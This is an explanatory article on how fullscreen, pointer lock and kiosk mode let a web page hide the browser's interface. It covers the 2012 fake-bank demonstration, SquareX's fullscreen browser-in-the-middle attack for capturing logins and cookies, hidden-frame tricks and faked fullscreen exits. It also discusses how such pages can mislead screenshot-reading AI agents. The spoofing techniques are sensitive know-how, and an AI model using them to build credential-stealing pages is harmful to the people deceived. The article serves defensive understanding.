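# Fullscreen, pointer lock and kiosk mode: how a page can remove the browser's own interface, and what protects people and screenshot-reading agents

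## Browser chrome, fullscreen and screenshot agents: the basic terms

Fullscreen, pointer lock and kiosk mode are browser features that change how much of the screen and mouse a web page controls. A page normally occupies a rectangle inside the browser's window. Fullscreen extends that rectangle to the edges of the display. Pointer lock hides the mouse cursor and sends all mouse movement to one element of the page. In kiosk mode, the browser starts up filling the screen and shows none of its own buttons or menus. Video players and games use fullscreen and pointer lock, while airport departure boards and library terminals run in kiosk mode.

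These functions create a security risk. A page that covers the whole screen also covers the browser's own interface, where a person can read a site's true address. The page can then display a copy of a browser with a false address, or a copy of the computer's desktop. WHATWG's *Fullscreen API*, the standard that Apple, Google, Mozilla and Microsoft maintain for page fullscreen, cites this danger as the reason that browsers should make people aware when something is displayed in fullscreen and should offer a way out that always works. Page fullscreen is fullscreen that a page requests, as opposed to fullscreen that a person starts from the keyboard.

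### Browser chrome and the line of death

*Browser chrome* is the part of the window that the browser itself draws, including the tabs, the address bar, the back button and the prompts that ask whether a site may use the camera. The term applies to every browser, not only Google's Chrome. A page's author controls every pixel in the rest of the window and can put a perfect picture of an address bar or a camera prompt there. In an ordinary window, the author cannot draw outside that area, so a page cannot copy the position of a real address bar.

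Eric Lawrence's blog post *The Line of Death* (2017) takes its title from a name he had recently heard for the boundary between the browser's strip at the top of the window and the page beneath it. The idea is that users are safe if they trust only the pixels above the line, but not if an attacker can persuade them to trust the pixels below it. The Register's *Chrome dev explains how modern browsers make secure UI just about impossible* (2017) identified Lawrence as a Google Chrome engineer.

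Suppose someone follows a link in an email to a page with PayPal's logo and fields for an email address and a password. The address bar, which is part of the browser's chrome, helps the user decide whether the page is genuine. The page itself doesn't, because a copy would look the same. If the address bar shows paypal.com and the connection uses HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, then the domain correctly identifies the site that will receive the password. If it shows paypal-account.com, which is Lawrence's example, the site has no connection with PayPal. The user learns only the domain from the chrome and has to know already which domain is the right one.

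In *Security Surfaces* (2025), Lawrence calls the address bar a security surface, meaning a part of an interface where users find information on which they base a security decision. His best-known example of something that is not a security surface is the label at the bottom left of Chrome's window that shows a link's destination. Chrome draws the label over the page's area, where a page can paint an identical one. A script can also change the link's destination when the user clicks.

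Some of what appears above the line also comes from the site. The site's owner picks the tab's icon and title, and everything after the domain in the address, so account-update.com/paypal.com has nothing to do with PayPal. The address bar is also a text box, so it can show an address the browser hasn't loaded. Lawrence describes a trick in which an attacker gets the user to drag a link into the address bar. Until the user presses Enter, the bar shows the dragged address while the browser stays on the malicious page, which can change its content to match.

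The browser's own strip is too small for everything it needs to show, so permission prompts hang down over the page. For a while, Chrome gave these prompts a small arrowhead that crossed the line between the strip and the page, something a page cannot draw. Some sites had already started to use fake arrowheads, and Lawrence expected most users to fall for them. As of version 70, Chrome appeared to have dropped the real one.

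People get less protection from the browser's interface than its design assumes. Emily Stark, who has led Chrome's work on security interfaces, argued in a 2019 talk, *The URLephant in the Room*, that web security relies on users noticing and understanding addresses, but that many rarely look at the address bar or know how to interpret it. Her publication list, Google Research's *Emily Stark*, includes an online survey of 1,880 people about the padlock icon that browsers used to mark an HTTPS connection. In the survey, 89% of respondents had misconceptions about what the padlock meant, and only 23% to 44% referred to it when asked to judge whether a site was trustworthy. The developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome and Edge, report in *Security Considerations for Browser UI* that their research found users have a poor understanding of the line between the browser's interface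 and the page, and that a familiar look, such as a logo or an account name, matters more to them than position. This suggests the address bar is a weak protection for inattentive people, but the domain it shows is still accurate, and a careful person or a piece of software can check it.

Attackers can exploit the confusion without fullscreen. In a picture-in-picture attack, the page draws a complete browser window, including the address bar, inside its own rectangle. Lawrence, who worked on Internet Explorer in 2007, recalls visitors from a large financial company showing him a printed screenshot of such an attack that year. They had passed it around their whole information security department, and nobody there could tell that it showed an attack. Lawrence could, but only because the fake window had Windows XP styling and the real one around it had Windows Vista styling. This is one anecdote,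 told ten years later, but the people in it were professionals looking for a trick. They had only a still image, so they could not move the mouse or try the buttons.

That printout still showed the real address bar somewhere, but fullscreen hides it. Lawrence mapped the areas of a browser window that an attacker can fill, and in his fullscreen version the danger zone is the entire screen. When a page goes fullscreen, the browser shows an entry notice, a short message telling the user what has happened and how to leave. Chromium's developers write that an attacker who covers this notice leaves no pixels on the screen that a user can trust.

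### Four ways to fill a screen

A browser window can fill all or nearly all of a display in four ways. They differ in who started the change and who can undo it, and a screenshot may not show either.

| State | Who starts it | What disappears | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximised window | The user, with a window button | Nothing | The user |
| User-started fullscreen | The user, with F11 or a menu | Tabs, address bar, toolbars, taskbar | The user; the page cannot |
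| Page fullscreen | The page, after a click or key press | All browser chrome and all other applications | The user, the page or the browser |
| Kiosk mode | Whoever launches the browser | Usually all browser chrome | Nobody from inside the browser, by design |

A maximised window is only a large ordinary window. It keeps the address bar, as Computer Hope's *Make the browser window full-screen* explains. On Windows the taskbar also stays visible, according to Online Tech Tips' *How to Enter and Exit Full Screen in Google Chrome*. On a Mac, the green button in the corner of the window enters full screen instead of maximising it, so the button for enlarging a window has different results on the two systems.

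Users can start fullscreen themselves by pressing F11 on Windows or Control, Command and F on a Mac. In Chrome, this hides the tabs, bookmarks, navigation buttons, extensions, address bar and Windows taskbar, according to PCrisk's *How to Enable Full-Screen Mode in Google Chrome*. A page has little control over user-started fullscreen. WICG's *Keyboard Lock*, a draft specification by Google engineers in a group that incubates new web features, distinguishes it from page fullscreen for this reason. The function a page uses to leave fullscreen has no effect, and the browser does not send the page the events that normally report entering or leaving fullscreen. WICG describes the original keyboard shortcut as the only exit, but PCrisk also mentions moving the mouse to the top centre of the screen in Chrome.

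Page fullscreen starts with a request from a script in the page, which the browser grants only if the user has just clicked or pressed a key. According to MDN's *Fullscreen API* reference, it removes the browser's entire interface and all other applications from the screen. The user can leave with Escape or F11. Fullscreen also ends when the user goes to another page, changes tabs or switches to another application. The page's script can end it at any time, and WHATWG allows the browser to do so whenever the browser deems it necessary.

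Someone with control of the computer turns on kiosk mode by starting the browser with an extra command-line option, before any page loads. According to Mozilla's *Firefox for Enterprise Kiosk mode*, this removes parts of the interface including the menus, address bar, tabs and close button, and F11 does nothing. Mozilla's *Enterprise Policies* describes a fullscreen state that no one can leave from within Firefox, and makes the kiosk's administrator responsible for ensuring that the content does not unexpectedly take people to another site. This matters because kiosk mode, unlike page fullscreen, continues when the page changes, so a link to a hostile site would give that site the whole screen.

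Microsoft Edge has two kinds of kiosk mode. The signage kind displays one site across the whole screen, while the public-browsing kind keeps several tabs and can show an address bar that people can read but not edit. Both block F11. Lawrence writes in *Lock down web browsing using Kiosk Mode* (2022) that kiosk browsing is not considered a security boundary and that a person at the machine has numerous ways to break out of it by default. Unlike the line of death, kiosk mode is meant to protect the computer from the person using it, and it does not protect that person from the page.

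Users usually know how a window came to be maximised or in F11 fullscreen because they pressed the button or key themselves. In a kiosk, the machine's owner chose to hide the chrome, and it is already gone when a user arrives. Page fullscreen is more of a problem because the site initiates it, and the site might want to deceive the user. The user may have clicked what looked like a play button. If the page then draws tabs, an address bar and a taskbar in the right places, the screen can look just like a maximised window on an honest site.

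### Agents that read screenshots

A screenshot agent is an AI system that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for this feature of its Claude models, describes the cycle. The model receives a task and requests a screenshot. Ordinary software called the harness captures the full display and returns the image. The model then requests an action, such as a left click at given pixel coordinates, text to type or a key to press, and the harness carries it out, usually on a virtual machine. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting anything further. The model has no direct connection to the computer. It can also request several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, and the harness has to return an image only for the screenshot (or for a zoom, a close-up of one region).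 Anything that appears on the screen and disappears between two images never reaches the model.

For tasks that stay inside web pages, Anthropic recommends a separate browser tool, which reads and acts on the page itself. An agent that works from screenshots is closer to a human user, since it has to tell from the pixels which program is open and which site it shows. But it does not watch the screen continuously, as a person can.

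Much of what browsers do about fullscreen assumes that someone is watching the screen. Chromium's *Chrome Fullscreen Security FAQ* names two cues that tell a user about the change, the notice that says to press Escape and the animation as the page expands to fill the screen. Both are brief. The FAQ acknowledges that users then have difficulty telling whether they are in fullscreen, because the website can control every pixel. A person may remember that the window expanded a moment ago, but an agent whose next screenshot comes after the notice has faded gets an image drawn entirely by the page.

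Other protections work even if nobody sees the screen change. For example, a page can enter fullscreen only just after a click or a key press. An Escape key that always works helps anyone who thinks to press it, though people are more likely to think of it if they saw the screen change. Most browser defences were designed for human viewers, so for each one we need to know how much it depends on a person seeing the change, and how well it protects an agent that sees only a series of still images.

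## How a fullscreen page imitates a browser or a desktop

A page goes fullscreen when its script calls the function requestFullscreen() on one of its elements, which can be any component of the page, such as a video, a block of text or the whole document. WHATWG's standard specifies the steps the browser then follows. These steps explain how one click can give a page the entire screen, and why everything on that screen then comes from the page.

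### What the browser does with the request

Before making an element fullscreen, the browser runs a list of checks, which the code comments in Servo, an open-source browser engine, reproduce beside the lines that carry them out. The element must be ordinary HTML, an SVG drawing or a MathML formula, and it can't be a dialog box. It must be attached to the page, and the page must have permission to use fullscreen. Permission matters mostly for frames, which are pages embedded inside other pages, because a frame from another site can go fullscreen only if the site that embeds it allows this. The browser can also refuse because of an earlier choice by the user, a limitation of the device or a security risk. Finally, there must be a user activation, the browser's short-lived record that the user has clicked or pressed a key. Turning a phone on its side also satisfies this check.

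These checks don't cover the element's contents, so a drawing of the Windows desktop passes just as a film does. The browser also doesn't check what the user meant to click on.

If the request passes, the browser uses up the activation, so each click allows one request. It then enlarges the page's viewport, the area in which it lays out the page, to the full size of the screen. The script can ask the browser to show or hide some navigation controls, but the browser may follow the user's preference instead. Under WHATWG's steps, the browser can then show a message explaining how to exit fullscreen, but it doesn't have to.

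The browser checks a second time that the script hasn't removed the element or moved it to another document, then puts the element in the top layer, a set of elements that it paints above everything else on the page. Built-in style rules stretch the element to the edges of the screen, remove its margins and cancel any scaling or rotation. The page's own styles can't override these rules. If the element is inside a frame, the browser does the same to the frame in the page that embeds it, and so on up to the outermost page.

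When a page enters fullscreen, the browser sends it a `fullscreenchange` event. Sites often use this event to swap a "full screen" button for an "exit" button, but a dishonest site can use it to tell when the real address bar is hidden and show a fake one.

The security section of WHATWG's Fullscreen standard is firmer than the standard's list of steps about telling people that a page is fullscreen, and it gives an overlay as an example of how to do so. This is meant to stop a site from deceiving people by "recreating the user agent [browser] or even operating system environment when fullscreen".

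Fullscreen ends when the user goes to another page, so a fake browser can't just load the next site. The one page that went fullscreen has to display the tabs, the address and the site that seems to be open. An attacker can do this with pictures, or with live images from a browser running elsewhere.

### A fake bank behind a real link

The W3C, a web standards body, published a draft of the fullscreen functions in July 2012 (W3C, 2012). Three months later, the programmer Feross Aboukhadijeh put a working demonstration of the attack online.

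Aboukhadijeh's page contained a link to Bank of America. The link used the bank's real address, so a visitor who held the mouse over it saw the correct destination. But a page's script can cancel the browser's normal response to a click. Aboukhadijeh's script cancelled the visit to the bank and used the same click to request fullscreen. It then revealed hidden pictures of the operating system's menu bar and a browser window showing the bank's address, a green padlock and the bank's website, so the visitor seemed to have reached the real site.

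Aboukhadijeh took screenshots of Chrome, Firefox and Safari on Windows, OS X and Ubuntu, and the page showed the set that matched the visitor's system. He cut the screenshots into pieces so that they could stretch to any screen size, and the page loaded them in advance so that they appeared without delay. The trick also worked on visitors already in fullscreen. It failed if the visitor opened the link in a new tab, because the script handled only a normal click. The bank's site was only a picture and couldn't collect a password, but Aboukhadijeh pointed out that a real attacker would use a working copy instead.

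He acknowledged that the imitation was imperfect. The screenshots wouldn't match the visitor's own bookmarks or menu bar programs. The clock in the OS X menu bar would almost certainly show the wrong time, and although a script could correct it, he didn't think it was worth the trouble. People who had customised their browser might notice that it had gone back to its standard look. Chrome on OS X also played a one-second animation on every switch to fullscreen, which might alert experienced users.

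He thought the attack was serious anyway because of change blindness, people's tendency to miss large and seemingly obvious changes in what they are looking at. He linked to a video of a psychology experiment that showed the effect outside the laboratory. He also guessed that at least 10% of web users would fall for the trick, but gave no test results to support that figure.

Change blindness makes the attack plausible, but only an experiment could show how many people would notice it. Someone who clicks a link expects nearly everything in the window to change, so a few missing bookmarks are easier to miss. The security staff in Eric Lawrence's story couldn't spot a fake browser window even when they were looking for a trick. However, the person who clicked Aboukhadijeh's link was watching the screen when it changed, and could have seen an animation or a notice that a printed screenshot doesn't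 include.

A victim also has to be able to type. Mozilla's developers foresaw fake login screens when they first drafted the feature, and planned to restrict the keyboard in fullscreen. In October 2012 Mozilla's documentation still described a warning that would appear when someone typed letters or numbers. Aboukhadijeh got no warning when he typed in Firefox or Chrome, and he was able to comment on a Facebook photo in fullscreen. Only Safari seemed to block typing.

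A reader reminded Aboukhadijeh that Internet Explorer once let sites open pop-up windows without the browser's own interface, so an attacker could draw a fake one. Microsoft removed that ability in 2004. The fullscreen function let pages use the same trick over a larger area, but only after a click. By 18 October 2012, Google, Mozilla and Apple were discussing what, if anything, to do about Aboukhadijeh's demonstration.

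### A real login page in someone else's browser

Aboukhadijeh's fake browser was a set of pictures with buttons that did nothing, and an attacker would have had to build a copy of the bank's site and keep it up to date. A browser-in-the-middle attack avoids the need for a copy by running a real browser on a separate computer and showing its screen inside a web page, using remote-desktop software such as noVNC. The victim's clicks and keystrokes go to the remote browser, which sends them to the real site. According to CyberInsider, a security news site, researchers at the University of Salento first formally described the technique in 2021.

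The login succeeds because the victim is logging in to the right site, only from the attacker's machine. The attacker can record the password and keep the cookies, the small files that keep a person signed in. Nothing inside the picture is wrong, so in an ordinary window the best remaining clue is the address bar of the victim's own browser, which shows the domain of the page that displays the picture. Fullscreen covers that address bar, which removes the clue.

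SquareX's *Fullscreen BitM*, published in May 2025, describes the combination of the two techniques. SquareX sells a browser extension that it says can stop such attacks, so it has an interest in making them look dangerous. The paper's example starts with a fake Google advertisement for Figma, a design tool, which leads to an imitation of Figma's site. The attacker can host the imitation with a large provider such as Amazon's cloud service, because many companies' filters trust such providers. The remote browser is already running in the page, minimised and out of sight. When the victim clicks "Log in", the script uses the click to put the remote browser into fullscreen, where it shows Figma's real login page. The victim signs in, starts working and can open more tabs for other services, while the attacker watches everything.

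A victim can't detect this by reading the address or pressing the window's buttons, because the remote browser really is on Figma's site and its buttons work. Some of the faults in the 2012 demonstration would remain, however, because the attacker's browser wouldn't have the victim's bookmarks or the tabs that were open a moment earlier.

SquareX says any click will do, because no major browser limits the kind of interaction or button that can trigger fullscreen. WHATWG's list of checks independently supports this, since it requires a recent activation but doesn't restrict its purpose. The evidence that the attack is common is weaker. TechRadar's *This worrying Apple Safari security bug could leave users wide open to cyberattacks* repeats SquareX's claim that it has seen multiple instances and a rise in their use, but gives no figures. Both TechRadar and CyberInsider relied on SquareX's account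 and did no testing of their own.

SquareX singled out Safari because it gives users less warning when a page goes fullscreen. Chrome, Edge and Firefox each show a brief notice, and Firefox's includes the site's domain. Safari showed only a swipe animation. SquareX argues that the animation is easy to miss and that most people don't associate it with fullscreen, but presents no user study to support this. Aboukhadijeh had independently described Safari's behavior in 2012, reporting a half-second animation followed by no indication at all.

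SquareX reported the problem to Apple. According to TechRadar, Apple will not pursue it because it considers the animation a sufficient signal. CyberInsider reports that Apple confirmed Safari was working as designed and would not change. Both accounts came through SquareX, so Apple's reasoning is public only through the company that was criticising it.

Apple can defend its position under the standard, which strictly requires neither a message nor an overlay. The dispute is about whether a half-second animation makes users aware that a page has gone fullscreen. CyberInsider calls the Safari behaviour a design oversight rather than a flaw in the code. SquareX accepts that the attack works in every browser and that people can also overlook the notices in Chrome and Firefox. In May 2025, Safari's warning was weaker than those in other browsers, which were only a few seconds of text.

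### Content from another site

In these attacks, the same site requests fullscreen and deceives the user. In March 2026, Farre (2026) reported a case to WHATWG's public issue tracker (issue 254) in which one site can request fullscreen and another can deceive the user.

Suppose a site embeds a well-known service's video player in a frame. A visitor clicks the player's fullscreen button, and the video fills the screen. The embedding site then hides the frame by changing one style setting, which reveals another part of its own page. Because the visitor chose to watch something from the video service, the new content, such as a request to sign in, can seem to come from that service too.

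When an embedded frame, such as a video player, requests fullscreen, the browser also enlarges the viewport of the outermost page, so the embedding site's page fills the screen behind the video. The browser's built-in style rules fix the size and position of the fullscreen element, but they don't stop a page from hiding it. *Removing :fullscreen-ancestor pseudo-class causes webcompat issue*, a message on a W3C mailing list, quotes the rule that the browser doesn't draw an element in the top layer, which includes fullscreen elements, if the page has hidden something that contains it.

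Removing the frame would have ended fullscreen. The 2012 draft had a rule for this, and so does the current standard. Hiding the frame leaves it in the page, so the rule doesn't apply and the browser stays in fullscreen after what the visitor wanted to see has gone.

An attacker could request fullscreen directly, but the frame adds another site's reputation. This could matter most in a browser whose notice gives a domain, since a visitor who has just read the name of a trusted video service has a reason to believe what appears next. Farre's report doesn't discuss the notice, so this is a likely consequence that he didn't demonstrate.

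He proposed that the browser should treat hiding the element like removing it. About an hour later, Pieters (2026) suggested that the standard could borrow HTML's existing definition of whether an element is "being rendered", meaning drawn on the page. Farre closed the issue as "completed" the next day, without explanation. The issue's title also changed from "Spoof/Attack vector for fullscreen spec" to "Fullscreen spec issue" by the next day, according to the index of that month's messages (W3C, 2026). The next few proposals for the standard were routine maintenance, and its current text still has no rule about hidden frames.

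Mozilla did change Firefox. The Mozilla bug report that Farre cited also appears in *CVE-2026-6762* (2026), an entry in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of security flaws. The entry describes a spoofing issue that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 and two long-term support versions. Mozilla (2026) announced the Firefox 150 fixes on 21 April, six weeks after Farre's message. The severity score in the database assumes that the attack needs some user action and does limited damage. Mozilla restricts access to the bug report, so the public can't see exactly what it changed. The bland new title and quick closure would fit a wish to keep the flaw quiet until a fix was ready, though nobody gave that as the reason. The fix is in only one browser, and the standard contains no instruction for other browser makers to follow it.

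In one older Firefox defect, Mozilla found that the entry notice didn't appear if the fullscreen request involved a frame that the page had hidden. A frame from another site could also keep the notice from appearing because of a 2022 flaw, which sourc7 reported in *requestFullscreen on iFrame from different origin able to not show fullscreen notification*. Mozilla rated that flaw high severity and fixed it.

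### A page that pretends to leave fullscreen

Aboukhadijeh's and SquareX's pages both depend on the victim not noticing the switch to fullscreen. A page can avoid this dependence by entering fullscreen openly and then faking the exit.

An attacker's film site can fake the exit from fullscreen. The user clicks the fullscreen button, reads the browser's notice and watches for an hour. Like most players, the site's player draws its own button for leaving fullscreen. When the user clicks it, the script keeps the page in fullscreen, shrinks the video and draws tabs, an address bar and a taskbar around it. The user seems to be back in an ordinary window, and the fake address bar can show any address the attacker chooses.

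The protections at entry don't help here, even though they all worked: the user clicked, wanted fullscreen, and saw and understood the notice. The deception hardly depends on change blindness, because the user expects an address bar to appear. A mismatch with the tabs and bookmarks that were open before the film could still reveal the fake window, but after an hour the user may not remember them well enough to compare.

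This case shows that the appearance of the screen is not a reliable sign of whether a page is in fullscreen. In WHATWG's model, a document is in fullscreen as long as it has a fullscreen element, meaning an element in the top layer that the browser has marked as fullscreen. Shrinking the video and putting a drawing around it doesn't remove that mark, so the page never left fullscreen. The viewport is still the size of the whole screen, and the browser has sent no fullscreenchange event since the film began.

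Memory alone doesn't solve the problem either. Someone who remembered the whole session perfectly would know that the page went fullscreen and that the user later clicked "exit", and would wrongly conclude that the page was no longer fullscreen. The same is true of a screenshot agent that keeps notes on its own actions.

A record of the browser's events can also mislead, because the standard allows a page to put one fullscreen element on top of another. Each request needs its own user activation, so this takes two clicks or key presses. It has legitimate uses, such as a slide show that plays one video in fullscreen and then returns to the slides. When a script calls the standard function for leaving fullscreen, the browser takes only the top element out of fullscreen and sends a fullscreenchange event. The element underneath still fills the screen, and it could be a drawing of a browser.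 Software therefore can't treat the event as proof that fullscreen has ended, and has to check that no fullscreen element remains.

When a person asks to leave fullscreen, usually by pressing Escape, the WHATWG standard requires the browser to clear every fullscreen element at once. The browser notifies the page only through an event, and the page needs a new user activation, such as a click, to return to fullscreen. Pressing Escape in what looks like an ordinary window is therefore a good test, as long as the page hasn't obtained a keyboard lock, which changes how Escape works. If the window shrinks or a second address bar appears, the page drew the original window. But a user who thinks fullscreen ended with the film has little reason to press Escape.

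The standard's rules make a faked exit possible, and the closest recorded incident is a Firefox defect, CVE-2022-22743, in which the real exit failed. In the recorded test, a visitor clicked a frame, and the browser went fullscreen and immediately moved to a different page. Pressing Escape several times left the browser in fullscreen, with only the operating system's taskbar visible. Fullscreen ended when the visitor moved to a different site. The person who reported the defect pointed out that an attacker could instead send the visitor to a spoofed site and keep them there, holding the screen for the whole session. Mozilla has since closed the bug.

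## Entering fullscreen: the required click and the notice

A page can hold the whole screen without the user's knowledge only if the user has recently clicked or pressed a key and then misses or disregards the message that most browsers display. Browser makers chose these safeguards over stricter ones they considered, including a permission prompt and disabling letter keys.

### What counts as a click

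Pressing a mouse button, tapping a touch screen or pressing a key creates a user activation, except for the Escape key and shortcuts reserved by the browser. Moving the mouse doesn't, and neither does a click event that a script generates inside the page. A click that a screenshot agent's harness sends through the operating system counts the same as a person's click. An unused activation expires within a few seconds.

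Under WHATWG's steps, the browser uses up the activation before its second round of checks, so a request that fails those checks still uses up the click, and the page gets a `fullscreenerror` event. Chrome adopted this rule fairly late. In May 2019, Chromium developer Wei (2019) switched off an automated test in *Disable one fullscreen layout test* because the test had become unreliable after Chrome began to use up the activation. It wasn't certain then that the change would stay.

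The click requirement stops a page from going fullscreen as it loads, or on a timer while someone is reading. It also makes it harder to misuse a window that nobody is looking at. Quan (2016) described on WHATWG's issue tracker how an attacker could open a window in the background, make it fullscreen unseen, and start the imitation when the user switches to it.

The click requirement doesn't stop a page that gets a real click on some pretext, as Aboukhadijeh's and SquareX's pages did. Chromium's developers note that a script can also check whether the activation from a click is currently in force.

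Mozilla discussed a design that would have closed this gap. In April 2011 comments on its planning notes, *Gecko:FullScreenAPI*, a reviewer named Jesse wanted the fullscreen button on the browser's own toolbar, where a page can't disguise it as something else. Jesse conceded that this would make things harder for YouTube videos embedded in other sites. Robert O'Callahan, who designed the first version of the feature, objected that the browser wouldn't know which element on a page to enlarge, and that people looking for a button inside the video player wouldn't find the one on the toolbar. Sites kept their own buttons, so the browser has to accept a click on anything in the page.

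Google has since made an exception to the click requirement with a Chrome setting called Automatic Fullscreen, which lets a site go fullscreen without a click. Wasserman (2024) announced it in May 2024 in *Intent to Ship*. Chrome blocks automatic fullscreen by default, and a site can't ask for permission. Users can allow it for Isolated Web Apps, a kind of installed application, and a company's administrators can allow it for other addresses. The setting also lets browser dialogs appear without ending fullscreen. Two years later, in a discussion on WHATWG's tracker, Wasserman (2026) still saw difficult security problems in letting "drive-by sites" go fullscreen without a click, and thought those problems might extend to ordinary installed web apps.

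### Permission for embedded frames

Most commercial pages contain frames from other companies, such as adverts, maps and video players. If a click were all a frame needed to enter fullscreen, a careless tap on an advert would let it fill the screen. Browsers therefore require the embedding page's permission as well as the click.

Whether a frame can use fullscreen by default depends on its origin, the combination of protocol, domain and port that browsers use to tell sites apart. A frame from the same origin as the page around it has the same right to fullscreen as that page. Chrome adopted this behaviour in 2017, when *Reenable feature policy control over fullscreen* (iclelland, 2017) changed its tests to match. A frame from another origin has no right to fullscreen unless the embedding page grants it, usually by adding the `allowfullscreen` attribute to the frame. A document without the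 right can't pass it on, so no frame inside it can use fullscreen either.

This stops an advert that a news site loads in an ordinary frame from entering fullscreen, even if the reader clicks on it. It doesn't stop an advert whose script the news site runs directly in its own page, because that script has the same rights as the page.

The permission also does not limit what the frame can display. According to WHATWG, `allowfullscreen` has the same effect as granting fullscreen to every origin, so it remains valid if the frame moves to a different site. Until recently, Chrome ended fullscreen only when the outermost page moved, so a frame could load a different site and stay fullscreen. Chromium Daily Digest's *Chromium Digest* (2026), an automated summary of changes to Chromium's code, reports that in March 2026 the developers made fullscreen also end when the frame that requested it loads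 a new document. Jesse had asked for something similar in 2011, when Mozilla's draft did not require the browser to leave fullscreen on moving to a new page.

### Why browsers tell the user afterwards

The developers who designed fullscreen had seen problems with the prompt that browsers show before giving a site someone's location. A user could ignore the prompt and approve it much later through an icon in the address bar. Until then, the site had no way to detect whether the user was going to answer, so it was unclear whether it should show a warning or keep waiting. Some sites didn't work properly if the user ignored the prompt, and some still didn't if the user approved it later.

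Mozilla avoided the problem by having Firefox go fullscreen at once and then display a dialog over the page, where the user had to approve or deny the change. According to Mozilla's notes, it switched to this model so that the browser could decide each request immediately. A video player's script could then rearrange its controls or fall back on a smaller picture without waiting for the user's answer.

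The browser can also end fullscreen at any time, whereas it can't retrieve a location that a site has already received. This is a good argument as far as the screen itself is concerned, but a weaker one for a password that someone types into a fake login page during fullscreen, which the browser can't retrieve either.

Mozilla replaced the dialog in 2015 with a notice that disappears by itself. Verdi, a Mozilla employee whom the security team consulted about the interface, called the old model "more onerous" and argued that people had gone fullscreen by their own action, which the notice and a visible transition had made clear to them. Chrome made a similar change. Giuca's *Added flag simplified-fullscreen-ui* introduced an experimental switch that removed Chrome's prompt for fullscreen and pointer lock and granted both automatically. A comment in Chromium's code now calls the lack of a confirmation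 a decision made long ago "and that's not changing".

Replacing the dialog with a temporary notice made fullscreen more convenient but weakened the warning. The dialog stayed on the screen until someone answered it, so a distracted person or a screenshot-reading agent would still have found it a minute later. The notice disappears after a few seconds, so it protects only those who look at the screen during that time.

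### The plan for a keyboard without letters

Mozilla's early drafts gave pages two functions for entering fullscreen. One provided the full keyboard. The other disabled letters, digits and most punctuation but kept the space bar, Tab, the arrow keys and other navigation keys. Those keys were enough for a film or a slide show but not for typing a password, so browsers could let pages enter the restricted mode with fewer checks. If someone pressed a letter in that mode, some developers wanted the browser to leave fullscreen, while others wanted it to stay in fullscreen and show the warning again.

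Jesse pointed out that an attacker could do a lot even if people couldn't type letters. Some banks asked customers to enter their PIN by clicking on an on-screen keypad, to defeat software that records keystrokes, so a fake bank could do the same. On a touch screen, the page could imitate the device's own keyboard. It could also persuade people to do something afterwards, for example by showing a fake message from their bank with the attacker's phone number. O'Callahan replied that limiting the restricted mode to video controls, as Jesse suggested, would make it useless for anything except video, which browsers already handled.

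Mozilla dropped the restricted mode because it thought two kinds of fullscreen with different behaviour would confuse people. This left typing unrestricted in Firefox, as Aboukhadijeh found in 2012.

### What the notice says and how long it lasts

Because WHATWG's standard only says that browsers "should" make users aware of fullscreen, each browser maker has decided for itself what to show.

Chrome's notice usually tells the user to press Esc to exit fullscreen. Chromium's *Fullscreen Control* gives another wording, "Press and hold [ESC] to exit", and describes a round X button that appears when the mouse moves to the top of the screen. Because Chrome draws that button, someone who moves the mouse toward a fake address bar may bring up a real exit button.

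The source code that sets the notice's position and behaviour dates from 2012, and Chromium has often revised it. Chrome centres the notice 45 pixels below the top of the screen, about where a fake browser window would have its toolbar. It also sends an alert to accessibility software so that screen readers can announce the notice. According to the file that controls the timing, the notice stays up for 3.8 seconds. It then fades out over another 0.7 seconds, for a total of about 4.5 seconds.

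If 15 minutes pass without input, the notice returns at the next input. Chromium's code stores a time before which the notice stays hidden, and every input moves that time to 15 minutes in the future, so someone who clicks or types regularly never sees the notice again. On the fake film site of the previous section, a viewer who watched for an hour without touching anything would trigger the notice by reaching for the player's false exit button, and Chrome would show the real notice over the fake window for a few seconds. The notice would not return if the attacker faked the exit within the first 15 minutes, or if the viewer paused the film every ten minutes.

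Chromium delays further notices because it has recently shown one and assumes the user remembers it. On Chromium's review page for the redesign, a developer suggested a code comment saying that the browser "expect[s] the user remembers". The assumption is reasonable for a person who is busy in the same window, but it fails for anyone who didn't see the first notice and for an agent that doesn't retain the earlier screen.

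If a page enters fullscreen and the user hasn't interacted with its tab recently, Chrome shows the notice again at the first input, without waiting 15 minutes, in case the user wasn't paying attention. Google's Chromebook laptops also have a separate notice that, according to Chromium (2021), appears when the device wakes from sleep. Chromium's code hides this notice after four seconds.

In 2015 Firefox's notice lasted about four seconds and reappeared every time the user returned to the fullscreen window from another program. In *The fullscreen reminder shows up every time that you switch to Firefox*, Akhgari complained to Mozilla that this was "extremely bad". Verdi agreed that it was annoying and pointed out that neither Chrome nor Edge did it. Xidorn Quan defended the repeated notice because a page can detect when the user switches away and draw a fake browser, so someone who had forgotten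 about fullscreen would return to what looked like an ordinary window. Daniel Veditz, who spoke for Mozilla's security concerns, was less worried about a page that waited for the user to leave than about one that opened a new window on top of itself and then closed it to reveal the fake browser. He suggested a shorter, quieter reminder.

Akhgari replied that the reminder protects nobody, because a page can wait ten seconds, pretend to leave fullscreen and get the same result without the user switching windows. He claimed that this would work every time and in every browser. He had no trial showing that it would work every time, but WHATWG's rules do allow such a fake exit. Verdi rejected the compromise of a quieter reminder, arguing that the people who most needed it would miss it. Mozilla never resolved the complaint, and the report remains open.

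Safari on the Mac had no text to compare in 2025, only the animation that SquareX criticised.

In some other browsers, the notice has become more of a courtesy. *Improve messaging for fullscreen notifications*, a change to Firefox for Android by the developer pollymce, replaced a message telling people that they were in fullscreen, "which may be obvious", with one explaining how to get out. Brave, a browser built on Chromium, lets users turn the notice off, according to a thread on its forum. Both choices suit someone who meant to watch a video in fullscreen, but both rely on people noticing when a page goes fullscreen.

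### When a bug hides the notice

If a page can keep the notice from appearing or cover it, it doesn't have to wait for the notice to fade. Browser makers have fixed many bugs that allowed this, but they disagree about how serious these bugs are.

In January 2025 the Mozilla developer emilio, in *Full-screen notification doesn't show up anymore*, found that the test version of Firefox had stopped showing the notice. A change in how Firefox applied its style rules had placed the fullscreen page on top of the notice, and he fixed this by raising the notice above the page again. Mozilla rated the bug as moderate, which a reviewer said was usual for fullscreen without the notice. Mozilla had rated the 2022 flaw higher, though it also kept the notice from appearing.

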